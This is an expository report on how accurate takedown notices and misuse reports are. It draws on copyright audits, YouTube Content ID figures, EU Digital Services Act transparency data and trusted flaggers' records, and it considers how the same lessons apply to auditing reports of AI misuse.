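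Nearly every service described people using copyright complaints to silence critics, harass competitors or settle personal disputes. Several found that the worst notices came from first-time or occasional senders, and had staff read every notice from those senders. At one large company, up to 15 people might look at a difficult request. But most services removed the material when in doubt, and four removed everything they were asked to. One respondent described refusing a notice as "betting the company", because a court can award up to $150,000 per infringed work.

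The share of takedown requests a company grants depends partly on how closely it checks them. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76% of the 21 requests it received, and Reddit rejected 62% of 176. By contrast, *Copyrighting Copywrongs* (Seng, 2021) cites removal rates above 98% for Google in 2015 and of 99.77% for Microsoft's search engine Bing in late 2018. The senders and the material also differed, but it seems unlikely that Wikipedia rejected more requests only because it received worse complaints.

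Urban and colleagues did not interview the people whose material was taken down, so all of this comes from companies and senders.

### The audit of automated requests

For their second study, Urban and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from the more than 108 million in Lumen from May to October 2013, which were contained in 288,675 notices. Trained law students examined each sampled request. Almost all the requests asked Google to remove a link from its web search results. The sampled requests all appeared to come from automated systems, which search the web for titles and artists' names and report what they find. About 95% came through Google's programme for trusted high-volume senders.

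In 4.2% of the sample, the link led to something other than the claimed work. BPI, the British record industry's trade body, reported a film called *The House of Usher* while looking for songs by the singer Usher. An agency working for the television network HBO mistook an episode of *New Girl* for the series *Girls*. The same agency reported page 280 of a site's search results for "real estate agent" while looking for copies of the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*.

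If the sample is typical, about 4.5 million of the 108 million requests had this fault. Urban and colleagues give a range of 2 to 7 million, but they used the margin of error for a share near 50%. The usual margin for a share of 4.2% gives about 3.5 to 5.5 million.

Google must have granted many of the mismatched requests. It refused about 2.5% of all requests in 2011 and 2012 and under 2% in 2015. If its refusal rate in 2013 was similar, it granted at least two-fifths of the mismatched requests, even if every request it refused was mismatched.

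Some senders were also still reporting links to four file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012. One agency, MarkMonitor/DtecNet, sent more than 57,000 such requests. These requests removed no one's content, since the pages no longer existed, but they show that some senders were not checking their lists.

### Questionable requests and wrong ones

The most quoted result of the audit is that 28.4% of the requests raised questions about their validity. Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017), in *Takedown in two worlds*, the peer-reviewed version, put the share at 31%. The main reasons were:

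- In 10.6% of requests, the reviewer had trouble locating the infringing material, usually because the link led to a page listing many works.
- In 4.6%, the sender did not identify any particular work.
- In 7.3%, the target might have been fair use, an exception in American law that lets people use parts of a work without permission for purposes such as criticism or teaching.
- In 2.3%, the complaint seemed to be about something other than copyright.

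A questionable request isn't necessarily wrong. A page that lists 50 files may well include the pirated one, and a court might decide that a remix infringes. The reviewers meant that a person should check these requests before anyone acts on them. Only the mismatches were plainly mistaken, so citing this audit as proof that 30% of takedown requests are false overstates its finding about sevenfold.

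The share of wrong requests could still be well above 4.2%. In 26% of cases the reviewers could not examine the targeted material, because it had been removed or the site had gone offline. They assumed that these requests were valid unless something suggested otherwise. If all of them had been mismatches, the share would have been about 30%. That is very unlikely, but the sample alone can't rule it out. Google also withheld requests that it had rejected as duplicates, which made senders look more careful than they were.

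The mistakes probably did less harm to lawful speech than one might expect from their number, because about 70% of the requests targeted torrent and file-search sites, where most of the material may well have been pirated.

### Image search and one determined sender

Automated requests are so numerous that a random sample of the whole archive contains almost nothing from ordinary people. Auditors can avoid this by studying one part of the archive separately. Researchers at the University of Haifa, including Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren, set out to examine all the notices in the 2013 data that concerned Israeli web addresses. Urban and colleagues chose Google Image Search, which had received about 33,000 requests, and sampled 1,732 of them. Individuals and small businesses sent most of the sampled requests, apparently without automation.

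One woman in Sweden sent 52.9% of the requests in the sample, and none of hers was a proper copyright complaint. Urban and colleagues give her the pseudonym Ella Miller. She was in a dispute over modelling photographs of herself, and she mostly reported forum threads and blog posts that she considered defamatory or threatening.

Of the sampled requests, 70.2% were questionable, or 36.8% when Miller's were excluded. The first figure describes the workload of Google's reviewers, who had to deal with all the requests, while the second is a better guide to how other people use the form. Even the second figure depends on a few senders, because the seven most active, including Miller, accounted for 78.3% of the sample. It might have been quite different if one or two of the others had sent few requests in those six months.

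Miller sent over half of the requests in the sample, but she is only one of its 197 senders, or about 0.5%. An audit should publish both counts. A provider that saw only the request count might conclude that the public can't be trusted with a reporting form, when the problems came largely from one person.

Miller may also have been right that people were harassing her, but her requests failed because copyright law doesn't cover harassment. Someone in her position might still file a copyright report because it can succeed where other reports fail, as it did in the experiment on X. Auditors are legally correct to code such a report as invalid, but a company that then discards it may miss a real victim.

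Among the other senders, 15.1% of requests raised issues outside copyright or involved material that copyright barely protects. Many came from people who wanted a photograph of themselves removed, or from shops disputing the use of product photos. A French theme park asked Google to remove an image because it no longer matched the park's branding. Another 11.6% of requests raised a fair use question, and over half of those targeted news sites. About a quarter of these senders' requests targeted social media and about a sixth personal websites or blogs, so their mistakes were more likely than a bot's to affect an ordinary person's speech.

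### Bots and people make different mistakes

| Problem | Automated requests to web search | Requests to image search, without Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Work or target not properly identified | About 15% | 2.9% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Subject matter unsuited to a copyright notice | 2.3% | 15.1% |

When software makes mistakes, it tends to identify the wrong page rather than misapply the law. People usually know exactly which page they object to but often misunderstand what copyright covers. The comparison is imperfect because the web search requests mostly concerned music, films and pornography, while the image search requests mostly concerned pictures. Still, the services interviewed had also noticed that small senders misunderstood copyright.

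The two kinds of mistake need different remedies. A simple program can catch a dead link or a title that doesn't match, but a person has to read a complaint to realise that it is about privacy rather than copyright. A bot's mistakes also come in batches, since one outdated entry in a list of target sites can produce thousands of bad requests. Correcting the entry stops them all, so they are easier to fix if anyone notices.

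Bad notices were already a problem before bots were common. Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter reviewed 876 notices sent up to August 2005, when copyright owners sent nearly all of Google's notices themselves. According to Seng's summary, 37% had serious legal flaws or departed significantly from the required form. That is close to the 36.8% for image search, but the two audits counted different things and the match is probably a coincidence.

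Automation multiplied the number of requests. Seng counted 3.8 million in the archive for 2011 and 565 million for 2015. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search processed over five billion in 2025, after a surge mostly from one agency, Link-Busters. Many of the reported pages had never been in Google's index, so there was nothing to remove. An error rate measured in 2013 may not apply to requests like these.

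Unlike Urban and colleagues, Seng used software to check more than three million notices sent to Google from 2011 to 2015. At least 5.5% didn't describe the copyrighted work, and at least 9.8% had an empty request, named the wrong site or gave a dead address. But almost all had the required signature and declarations. A web form can require senders to tick a box before continuing, but this doesn't ensure that their claims are accurate.

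Seng avoided sampling error by checking every notice, but his software could find only defects that a program can recognise, so it couldn't distinguish a parody from a pirated copy. His percentages are shares of notices, which contained an average of 431 requests each in 2015, so they can't be added to those of Urban and colleagues or compared with them directly.

Senders that a company trusts can be careless too. Urban and colleagues cite Seng's earlier finding that Google granted 96.2% of its trusted senders' requests, slightly less than its overall rate of 97.5%. For three of those senders, the rate was under 86%. Google expelled an agency from its trusted-sender programme in 2012, and Seng believes it was leakID. LeakID continued to work for Microsoft until 2013, when Microsoft dropped it after it had reported Microsoft's own website for piracy.

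Seng proposes that senders be required to check their links before submitting them, and that companies put senders who repeatedly make mistakes in a "slow lane". This seems sensible for high-volume senders, but it would be unfair to someone who reports once, makes a mistake and needs help quickly.

### YouTube's open form and its restricted tools

Anyone can request a removal through YouTube's web form, and approved users get more powerful tools. The Copyright Match Tool finds likely copies of a user's videos, and the Enterprise Webform is for those who send many requests. YouTube published the following results for the second half of 2023.

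| | Public web form | Copyright Match Tool | Enterprise Webform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely false claim of ownership | 6.17% | 0.96% | 0.00% |
| Invalid for another reason | 6.48% | 4.04% | 1.34% |
| Video removed | 86.30% | 94.93% | 98.60% |
| Removals that led to a counter-notice | 7.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

YouTube classifies a request as abuse when its reviewers think the sender deliberately made a false claim. Most of the other invalid requests came from people who left out information or used the copyright form for another kind of complaint, such as trademark infringement.

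Abuse has generally remained more common in requests made through YouTube's web form than through its other removal tools. In YouTube's first report, 8.6% of web form requests were abusive and 6.5% were invalid, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. For 2025, TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that just over 6% were abusive, more than ten times the rate for the other tools. Uploaders sent counter-notices against 9.9% of web form removals that year, or about 267,000.

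Vetting probably explains part of the gap between the tools, because approved users risk losing access if they misuse the tool. But they are also more experienced and often have lawyers, and YouTube may examine their requests less closely. A rate of 0.00% means only that YouTube's reviewers found almost no abuse. YouTube acknowledges that it cannot determine who owns a copyright, so some of the requests it granted must also have been wrong.

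Closing the web form would remove most of the abuse YouTube detects, but it would also shut out many copyright owners. In 2025, 295,531 of them used the form, while 4,454 used Content ID, YouTube's automatic matching system.

### Why few disputes don't prove few errors

Owners give Content ID a reference copy of a work, and the system compares it with every upload and automatically claims any video that matches. A bad reference copy can therefore cause many bad claims. A news channel once supplied public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover, which led to claims against everyone else who had used it, including NASA.

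In 2025, YouTube's Content ID made about 2.5 billion claims. Uploaders disputed only 0.51% of them but won 67% of those disputes, overturning about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total.

The estimated share of wrong claims depends on what fraction of wronged uploaders dispute them. If all of them do, 0.35% of claims are wrong. If one in ten does, the share is about 3.5%, and if one in fifty does, it is about 17%. Nobody has measured the fraction who dispute. The calculation can also overestimate wrong claims, because an uploader wins automatically if the owner doesn't respond within 30 days, and some of those claims were presumably valid.

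Uploaders have good reasons not to dispute mistaken claims. Copyright owners choose to take the advertising revenue on over 90% of claims instead of blocking the video, so a hobbyist who earns nothing from a video usually loses little. Someone who earns a living on YouTube has more to lose from a mistaken claim, but also from a failed dispute, which can lead to a formal removal that counts as a strike, and three strikes close the account. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that creators feel pressure from YouTube not to dispute claims.

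Uploaders have even more reason to avoid formal counter-notices, which give their name and address to the accuser and risk a lawsuit. Only one of the companies and senders that Urban and colleagues interviewed saw more than a handful of counter-notices a year. In the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded only 21.4% of the counter-notices it received to the person who had requested the removal, and rejected most of the rest as incomplete or poorly explained. Search engines don't have to tell a website's owner about a removal, so the owner may never learn of it.

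Dispute rates can still be informative when the people affected have similar reasons to object. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual Content ID claims and 0.54% of automatic ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. People may make more mistakes than the matching software, or they may handle the harder cases.

### What rightsholders reply

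Copyright owners see these audits as one-sided. The senders interviewed by Urban and colleagues accepted that enforcement on this scale would produce some errors, and said they used human checks to limit them. Google has reason to complain about bad notices, but it has described the vast majority of those it receives as well founded. The audits are consistent with Google's description, since about 70% of the automated requests had no visible defect and many of the questionable ones may have been correct.

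Copyright owners also point out that a counter-notice can be false. One sender had received seven counter-notices in two years, after sending nearly 9,000 notices to Google. Two resulted from the sender's administrative errors. The other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites that, in the sender's view, knew it would never sue them in those countries.

Copyright owners' best argument is that nobody measures under-removal. An audit begins with the notices people sent, so a pirated film that nobody reported can't appear in it. Owners also complain of a "whack-a-mole" problem, in which new copies appear as soon as a company removes one. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes a 2025 investigation that found unauthorised uploads with over 250 million views in total. More than 200,000 people had watched a copy of Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch*. YouTube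 answered that Content ID had flagged 2.2 billion videos in a year, but that figure doesn't measure how many it missed.

The owners are right that recall matters as well as precision. But missed copies don't justify wrongful removals, and a company can easily have too many of both. Researchers could estimate recall by searching a site for copies of chosen works and checking how many had been reported.

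### Auditing reports of AI misuse

Unlike copyright auditors, people auditing reports of AI misuse would often have no public file to examine, and many reports would stay unsettled.

If auditors examined 1,000 reports to an AI company and could settle only 300, of which 240 were correct, precision among the settled reports would be 80%. Precision across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, depending on how many of the other 700 were correct. If the auditors assumed that all 700 were valid, as Urban and colleagues did with missing pages, they would report 94%. They should publish the unsettled share separately. The settled reports would also be unrepresentative, since they would tend to be the ones that contain an API key or a link to a shared chat. Access to the company's logs would let auditors settle many more reports, but not those that depend on whether someone consented.

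The lessons about senders from copyright probably apply to AI, but the percentages should not be carried over. One persistent person could easily send half of a small AI company's reports, so the company should count senders as well as reports. Software can check at once whether a link works or a key has the right format, leaving reviewers more time for complaints that need judgement. The company also shouldn't treat a low number of appeals as evidence that its suspensions are correct, because a wrongly suspended user can often just switch to another chatbot.

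A public archive like Lumen would be a bad idea for reports of AI misuse. A copyright notice usually names a song or a film, while a misuse report may contain a fake nude, a victim's name or part of somebody's private conversation. Approved researchers could use a closed archive instead, but AI companies would have to agree to contribute to it or be required to by law.

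## What platforms and trusted flaggers record

Auditors of copyright notices can judge for themselves whether each request is valid, but for most other kinds of report, the only figures come from the companies that receive the reports and the organisations that send them. These figures usually show what happened after a report, but seldom show whether the report was right.

Many of the records that platforms and trusted flaggers keep exist because of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). According to the European Commission, platforms must publish how many notices they receive from users and from trusted flaggers, how out-of-court disputes end, and how many users they suspend for misusing the service. Very large platforms must report at least every six months, and since July 2025 they have had to use a common template.

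### Notices beside the platforms' own removals

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the new format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table shows how often each of eight platforms took action against content or accounts. The own-initiative column covers breaches of the platform's own rules, which account for nearly all such actions.

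| Platform | Own initiative | After ordinary notices | After trusted flaggers' notices | Share that followed a notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 155,213 | 1,116 | 0.09% |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 89,275 | 476 | 0.16% |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 484 | none listed | 0.01% |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 1,362 | 362 | 0.001% |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 2,961 | 407 | 0.02% |
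| TikTok | 258.7 million | 95,993 | 120 | 0.04% |
| X | 20.9 million | 388,095 | 922 | 1.8% |
| YouTube, with ads | 78.2 million | 418,761 | 84 | 0.5% |

Altogether, the platforms acted about 794 million times on their own initiative and 1.16 million times after a notice, so about one action in 690 followed a notice. Trusted flaggers' notices led to 3,487 actions, or about one in 230,000 of all actions.

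These shares compare notices with what the platforms removed. They don't measure recall, because nobody knows how much harmful content stayed up. Classifiers also remove many posts before anyone can report them. If a platform switched its classifiers off, users would presumably report much of what the classifiers now catch.

Most flags aren't formal notices, so the notice columns also leave them out. LinkedIn removed 11,945 pieces of hate speech in the same half-year and found only 136 of them without a user report, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It received 25 formal notices, nine of them from trusted flaggers, so ordinary flags evidently led to nearly all of these removals.

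Of the hate speech TikTok removed, it took down 96.3% before any user reported it, according to Social Media Today. Users therefore played a part in at most 4% of TikTok's hate-speech removals, compared with about 99% of LinkedIn's. Most of the difference probably comes from how much each company searches for hate speech itself, since LinkedIn's users are unlikely to be that much more vigilant.

The same caution would apply to an AI company's figures. If the company banned 10,000 accounts after its own checks and ten after outside reports, it might have excellent monitoring, a reporting form that is hard to find, or both. The ten could still be cases that its own checks would have missed.

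### Two counts of the same decisions

Platforms also send a record of each restriction to the Commission's public database. The database and the half-yearly reports should agree, but Trujillo and colleagues found that they often don't. Snapchat listed 2,961 actions after ordinary notices in its report and 1,755,538 in the database. Notices led to about 72% of Snapchat's actions according to the database, but 0.02% according to its report. X reported 388,095 actions after ordinary notices but attributed none to such notices in the database. YouTube reported 84 actions after trusted flaggers' notices but recorded only one in the database.

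Trujillo and colleagues found the database generally less complete and consistent than the reports, which is a reason to prefer the reports. But the share for any single platform could be badly wrong. The combined share is more reliable, because taking the higher count of notice-based actions for every platform raises it only from 0.15% to about 0.4%.

Platforms also use the template to report how well their automated systems perform. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, while Instagram reported 97% and 73%. For users' content on YouTube, the reported recall was 0.15%, even though accuracy was 98.9%. Accuracy counts every correct decision, including each decision to leave alone a post that breaks no rules, so it can be very high when violations are rare. In the earlier example of a million accounts with 1,000 misusers, software that never flagged anyone would be 99.9%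 accurate.

A platform that hasn't reviewed a random sample of its content can measure recall only against violations it found some other way. Facebook's 52% recall figure therefore doesn't show that its software finds half of the harmful content on Facebook.

### How often and how fast platforms act

In the first half of 2024, TikTok received around 144,000 reports of illegal content and removed more than 22 million items for breaking its rules (TikTok, 2024). The reports concerned about 100,000 separate items, and TikTok found that about 29% broke the law or its policies, according to Swipe Insight's *TikTok Publishes Third Transparency Report on EU Content Moderation*.

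That 29% is closer to a measure of precision than a count of removals is, because it reflects a judgement about the content. But TikTok made that judgement, and a rushed reviewer can wrongly accept or reject a report. TikTok could also agree with the reporter that a post should be removed but disagree that it was illegal.

The number of reports can differ a lot from the number of items reported. In the second half of 2025, TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech about 30,128 items, or nearly two per item, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok Publishes First Report on EU Hate Speech Removal*. An item could receive several reports because it circulated widely or because people had agreed to report it.

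TikTok's median response time for those reports was 3.05 hours, and it reviewed 88.7% of the flagged content within 24 hours. Under the EU's hate-speech code, companies should review at least 50% of test notices in that time, according to the European Commission, so the target is not very demanding.

In the first half of 2025, TikTok cut its median response time for trusted flaggers, whose reports get priority, by 20 hours, according to its *Digital Services Act* (2025). The previous median must therefore have been more than 20 hours. Over the same period, its median for government orders fell from six hours to three. Trusted flaggers' earlier wait may have been longer because they send harder cases, but government orders also have legal force that their notices lack. Snapchat aims to answer trusted flaggers within 48 hours, and its median response time is much shorter, according to Better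 Internet for Kids (2026), an EU online-safety programme.

A platform that answers reports quickly may not have reviewed them carefully. Social Media Today reported that TikTok had 6,354 moderators covering the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report for the first half of 2026. TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in that half-year, 94.1% of them by software without human review. A company with few people to read outside reports can hardly give each one much attention.

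Smaller services can work differently. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, lists 120 notices by type for the second half of 2025, including 38 about hate speech and 26 about terrorism. It has never used automation to handle them. Small AI companies are probably more like Tumblr than TikTok. They could have a person read every report, though a single organised campaign could suddenly multiply their workload.

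The number of senders a platform suspends for unfounded notices is an imperfect measure of how common bad reports are, because a low number could mean that senders are honest or that the platform rarely suspends anyone. The accounting firm KPMG compared the independent audits that the DSA requires and found that content moderation duties had drawn the most negative opinions, especially the duties on complaints, trusted flaggers and protection against misuse. When auditors doubt that platforms follow the misuse rules properly, a low number of suspensions is weak evidence that few people abuse the reporting forms.

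### Ninety trusted flaggers

National regulators had designated 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states by 6 November 2026, according to Jahangir's *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (2026). That was up from just over 70 in late May, when the European Commission published *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026). The flaggers include child-protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations and private anti-piracy firms. A handful are public bodies, such as financial supervisors that report scams. None is a law enforcement body or an EU agency, though in October the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, should seek the status.

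Trusted flaggers send around 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to the Commission's draft guidelines, as quoted in Euroconsumers' (2026) response to them. In the eight platforms' reports, trusted flaggers' notices account for about 0.3% of the actions that followed notices. Together, these figures suggest that a trusted flagger's notice is about three times as likely to lead to action as anyone else's. The comparison is rough because the 0.1% covers more platforms and perhaps another period, and one notice can lead to several actions.

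Platforms also have voluntary arrangements with organisations they choose themselves, often for their reputation. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes the Commission's May 2026 study, which found 47 such schemes, of which platforms ran 31, civil society groups 12 and governmental organisations four. The most common subjects were intellectual property, online violence and the protection of minors. YouTube's Priority Flagger Program and Meta's Trusted Partner Programme are open to organisations with expertise in any policy area, so a group specialising in AI misuse could in principle join. Reports through these schemes may not count as trusted flaggers' notices under the DSA, in which case the official figures understate how much platforms rely on expert reporters.

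### A hotline that checks reports first

The French association Point de Contact takes reports from the public, decides which ones concern illegal content, and notifies the companies hosting it. In 2025 it received 122,317 reports and classed 45,086 items as illegal, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). If each report concerned one item, the association's analysts judged about 37% of the reports correct.

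This is the closest figure to a measure of precision in any of these records, because people who don't run the platform reviewed the material and applied the law. It is still the hotline's own judgement, with no published check by a second reviewer. Some of the other 63% may have been duplicates, or content that was harmful but lawful.

Point de Contact sent 29,640 notifications, and companies removed 28,800 items, or 97%, according to Better Internet for Kids. The notifications were about a quarter as numerous as the public's reports and much more likely to be right. An AI company would benefit from the same filtering, at least for reports that hotline analysts can check without the company's logs.

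The 97% is the share of Point de Contact's notifications that companies acted on as asked. They may have done so because the notifications were right, or because they trusted the hotline enough not to look closely. The hotline also sent about 15,000 fewer notifications than there were items classed as illegal. It may have passed the other items to the police or to hotlines abroad, or found that they were no longer online.

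Companies removed 99.88% of the child protection material but only 64% of the non-consensual intimate images. If these had been the only two categories, an overall removal rate of 97% would have required about 92% of the notifications to concern child protection. The average is therefore a poor guide to what happens when an adult reports an intimate picture of herself.

The most likely explanation is consent, which matters only for the pictures of adults and which a reviewer can't see. Even a recognised expert flagger could not get about a third of these pictures removed, and the pharmacist in Ghent has no such status to help persuade Instagram.

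### One flagger, nine services

The association e-Enfance runs France's 3018 helpline for young people. According to its *Transparency Report 2025*, it made 4,150 requests to remove content or accounts in 2025. Of these, 1,946 concerned online platforms and fell under its trusted flagger status. Another 2,199 concerned private messaging services, which the DSA's notice rules don't cover, and the remaining five went to other hosts. More than half of the requests were therefore outside the system that gives e-Enfance's notices priority.

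The helpline counted notices and removals for nine services:

| Service | Notices | Removals | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,021 | 845 | 83% |
| Instagram | 326 | 181 | 56% |
| Snapchat | 227 | 97 | 43% |
| X | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| Blogger | 63 | 34 | 54% |
| YouTube | 52 | 18 | 35% |
| Discord | 44 | 20 | 45% |
| Telegram | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| Roblox | 7 | 0 | 0% |

The Blogger rate is calculated from the counts, although e-Enfance printed it as 70%. The rate for all nine services together is 67%, but it falls to 48% without TikTok, which received more than half of the notices.

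These rates can't measure e-Enfance's precision. The same staff prepared the notices for every service, so they are unlikely to have been right 83% of the time about TikTok and only 23% of the time about X. The mix of cases may differ, but the services' own policies and effort must account for much of the gap. If helplines were scored by removal rate, the same helpline's score would depend heavily on which services the harassers used.

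X answered all 65 notices and removed content after 15, so a victim can infer little from a 100% response rate about whether the content will be removed. When platforms do act, some don't remove the content but only block it in France, where the helpline's callers may no longer see it but people elsewhere still can.

e-Enfance also sorted services into six levels by how they receive its notices.

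| Level | What the trusted flagger gets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dedicated portal with tracking and appeals | Meta, TikTok, Discord, eBay |
| 2 | A dedicated form or email address, with priority in principle but no tracking | Snapchat, Google, Telegram, WhatsApp |
| 3 | A general contact point, with no guaranteed priority or tracking | Shein |
| 4 | A general form or address that mentions trusted flaggers, with priority in principle but no tracking | X, Pinterest, Roblox, Reddit |
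| 5 | A general form or address that doesn't mention them, with no guaranteed priority | Temu, Twitch, CapCut, Yubo |
| 6 | No working way to report | Doxbin, KikFriender, Leakimedia, Rencontre Ados |

Services with better reporting channels had higher removal rates. The combined rates for the nine services were 75% at level 1, 47% at level 2 and 21% at level 4. Without TikTok, the level 1 rate falls to 54%, which is still the highest. A portal probably helps, if only because notices are less likely to get lost, but companies that care about these reports are also more likely to build one. Nine services are too few to separate the effect of the portal from the effect of the company's attitude.

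Better reports save platform reviewers time partly by shifting work to the people who prepare them. Preparing a report takes the helpline 60 to 75 minutes on average. If that applied to all 4,150 removal requests, the work would have taken 4,150 to about 5,200 hours, or roughly three people working full time for a year.

### Thousands of advertisements in one report

Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that investigates disinformation and scams, looks for fraudulent advertising on Facebook. Its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* states that the group sent Meta 1,468 reports between April and December 2025. Meta acted on 1,465 of them, removing 26,255 pages and about 5.9 million advertisements, an average of about 18 pages and 4,000 advertisements per report.

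The group can send such large reports because it searches Meta's public advertising library and maps pages that link to the same fraudulent sites. In its biggest case, thousands of pages posed as doctors or clinics to sell fake treatments, some with manipulated pictures of supposed medical professionals. The group sent 367 reports, and Meta removed 5,360 pages and two million advertisements. The pharmacist's advertisement was similar, but she could report only the one her customer had seen. Someone searching the library might have found the whole network.

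Debunk.org takes its 99.8% takedown rate as a sign of accuracy. Meta almost always agreed with its reports, which is some evidence that they were good, given how much documentation each one contained. But as with Point de Contact's 97% figure, nobody independent checked whether the pages should have been removed. The average report covered 18 pages, so a few legitimate ones could easily have been removed with the rest.

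A platform with a high takedown rate can also miss many violations or remove them late. In a campaign that promised refunds to fraud victims, Debunk.org found more than 50,000 advertisements on over 1,100 pages. Meta removed 29,156 of the advertisements and 874 of the pages. The advertisements often ran for only six to 15 hours, but Meta took 75.4 hours on average to decide on Debunk.org's reports, so many had probably finished before Meta acted. Removing the pages was still worthwhile because it stopped them from placing more advertisements.

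Response times also varied widely around the average. In the fastest week, Meta took an average of 7.4 hours over 76 reports, and in the slowest it took 332.8 hours, nearly two weeks, over ten. heise online's *Digital Services Act* describes a similar experience on a smaller scale at Germany's federation of consumer organisations. Facebook took seven days to react to the federation's report of an advertiser that posed as an animal sanctuary and sold €3 shoes for €25. AliExpress deleted nothing after any of the federation's three reports in 2025, even though one concerned a toy banned throughout the EU.

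### Flaggers and platforms don't count alike

The flaggers' figures are hard to reconcile with the platforms'. According to e-Enfance, TikTok removed content after 845 of its notices in 2025. But TikTok counted only 82 reports from all trusted flaggers in the first half of that year, and 120 actions after their notices in the second half. Facebook reported 1,116 actions after trusted flaggers' notices in the second half of the year, while Debunk.org alone counted 26,255 pages removed over nine months.

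One report can cover many items, which could explain much of the difference for Facebook. Platforms may also record a removal under their own rules even when a trusted flagger prompted it, or leave out reports that arrive through voluntary channels. So the 3,487 actions in the platforms' reports could greatly undercount what trusted flaggers achieve. Ten times as many would still be a tiny fraction of 794 million, but Debunk.org's results suggest that this fraction is a poor measure of trusted flaggers' value, because one well-researched report can expose an operation that the platform's own systems had let through thousands of times.

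AI companies could avoid this confusion by recording how many accounts each report named, how many of those they restricted, and whether their own monitoring had already found them. The last item would show how much the outside reports had added.

### What appeals add

Successful user challenges give some idea of how often platforms are wrong. In the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about content or accounts, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users had contested 165 million through the platforms' own complaint systems, so they won about 30% of the time, as Pingen notes in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

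People presumably contest the decisions they think are wrong, so we can't infer from contested decisions that platforms get 30% of all their decisions wrong. Some uncontested decisions are also wrong, as with Content ID claims.

We can also learn almost nothing from these reversals about the quality of outside reports. Only about one action in 690 follows a notice, so nearly all the reversed decisions probably began with the platform's own systems. A platform would have to publish a separate reversal rate for notice-based decisions before anyone could use it to judge the people who send notices.

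Independent dispute bodies are a better check than a platform's review of its own decisions, which may repeat the original mistake. But they have handled far fewer cases, just over 1,800 according to Pingen. In the second half of 2024, TikTok had 173 disputes before such bodies, which closed 59 and disagreed with TikTok in 17 (TikTok, 2025).

That is 29% of the closed cases, close to the rate for internal complaints. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 42%. The cases are also far from a random sample, since each needed a user determined enough to go to an outside body. Still, they show that an independent reviewer with more time sometimes disagrees with the platform, so a platform's decision to act on a report doesn't prove that the report was right.

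Dispute bodies can also review cases where a platform may have wrongly rejected a report. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about content that platforms left up as well as content and accounts they removed. If dispute bodies published separate reversal rates for these two kinds of dispute, along with what prompted each decision, researchers could estimate how often platforms wrongly remove content or accounts and how often they wrongly reject reports, at least in cases that people appeal.

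### Whether anyone counts AI separately

The Commission's database lets platforms label the content they restrict as synthetic media. TikTok, whose records Trujillo and colleagues found the most complete, never used the label. X applied it to almost all of its roughly 218,000 records and labelled only a few dozen as text. Because X carries an enormous number of text posts, most of its synthetic media labels are almost certainly wrong, and taking them at face value would greatly overstate its action against AI fakes. X also recorded nearly every decision as made by hand on the day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

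Meta counts the advertisements it removes for one kind of AI service, "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It removed over 344,000 of these advertisements between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. It also sent legal demands to 46 companies that had advertised the apps. The count doesn't show how many of the advertisements outsiders had reported or how many Meta missed.

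Trusted flaggers categorize their reports by the harm or the law involved. Debunk.org describes gambling advertisements with deepfakes of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo but doesn't count them. The main harms e-Enfance lists include intimate images, blackmail and identity theft, with no entry for AI-made material. None of Tumblr's 13 types of notice is specific to AI-made material either. The European Commission's spring 2026 list, *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, doesn't include AI among the flaggers' areas of expertise. There appears to be no usable count of outside notices about AI-generated content, let alone of those that identify the AI service misused to make it.

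Adding a tick box for AI to reporting forms would help only a little, because people who report a picture can often only guess that AI made it. Platforms are better placed to check the original file for watermarks and metadata, so they could add the label themselves after a notice arrives. They could also forward the notice to the AI company whose mark they found, so that the person who reported the picture wouldn't have to file a second report.

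## Interviews and surveys of people who report

Platforms' counts of reports leave out people who give up halfway through a form or decide that reporting is pointless. In the invented example of 1,000 misusers, outsiders reported a fifth of the misuse they had correctly attributed. Nobody has measured that fraction for AI, but researchers have asked people who report illegal content what gets in their way, and have watched some of them try to report it.

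### What trusted flaggers go through

Reporting should be easiest for trusted flaggers, because platforms must give their notices priority. For *There is literally zero funding* (2026), Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin interviewed eight people from seven trusted flagger organisations in late 2025, for about an hour each. They then discussed their findings in a 90-minute online workshop with seven people from five of the organisations.

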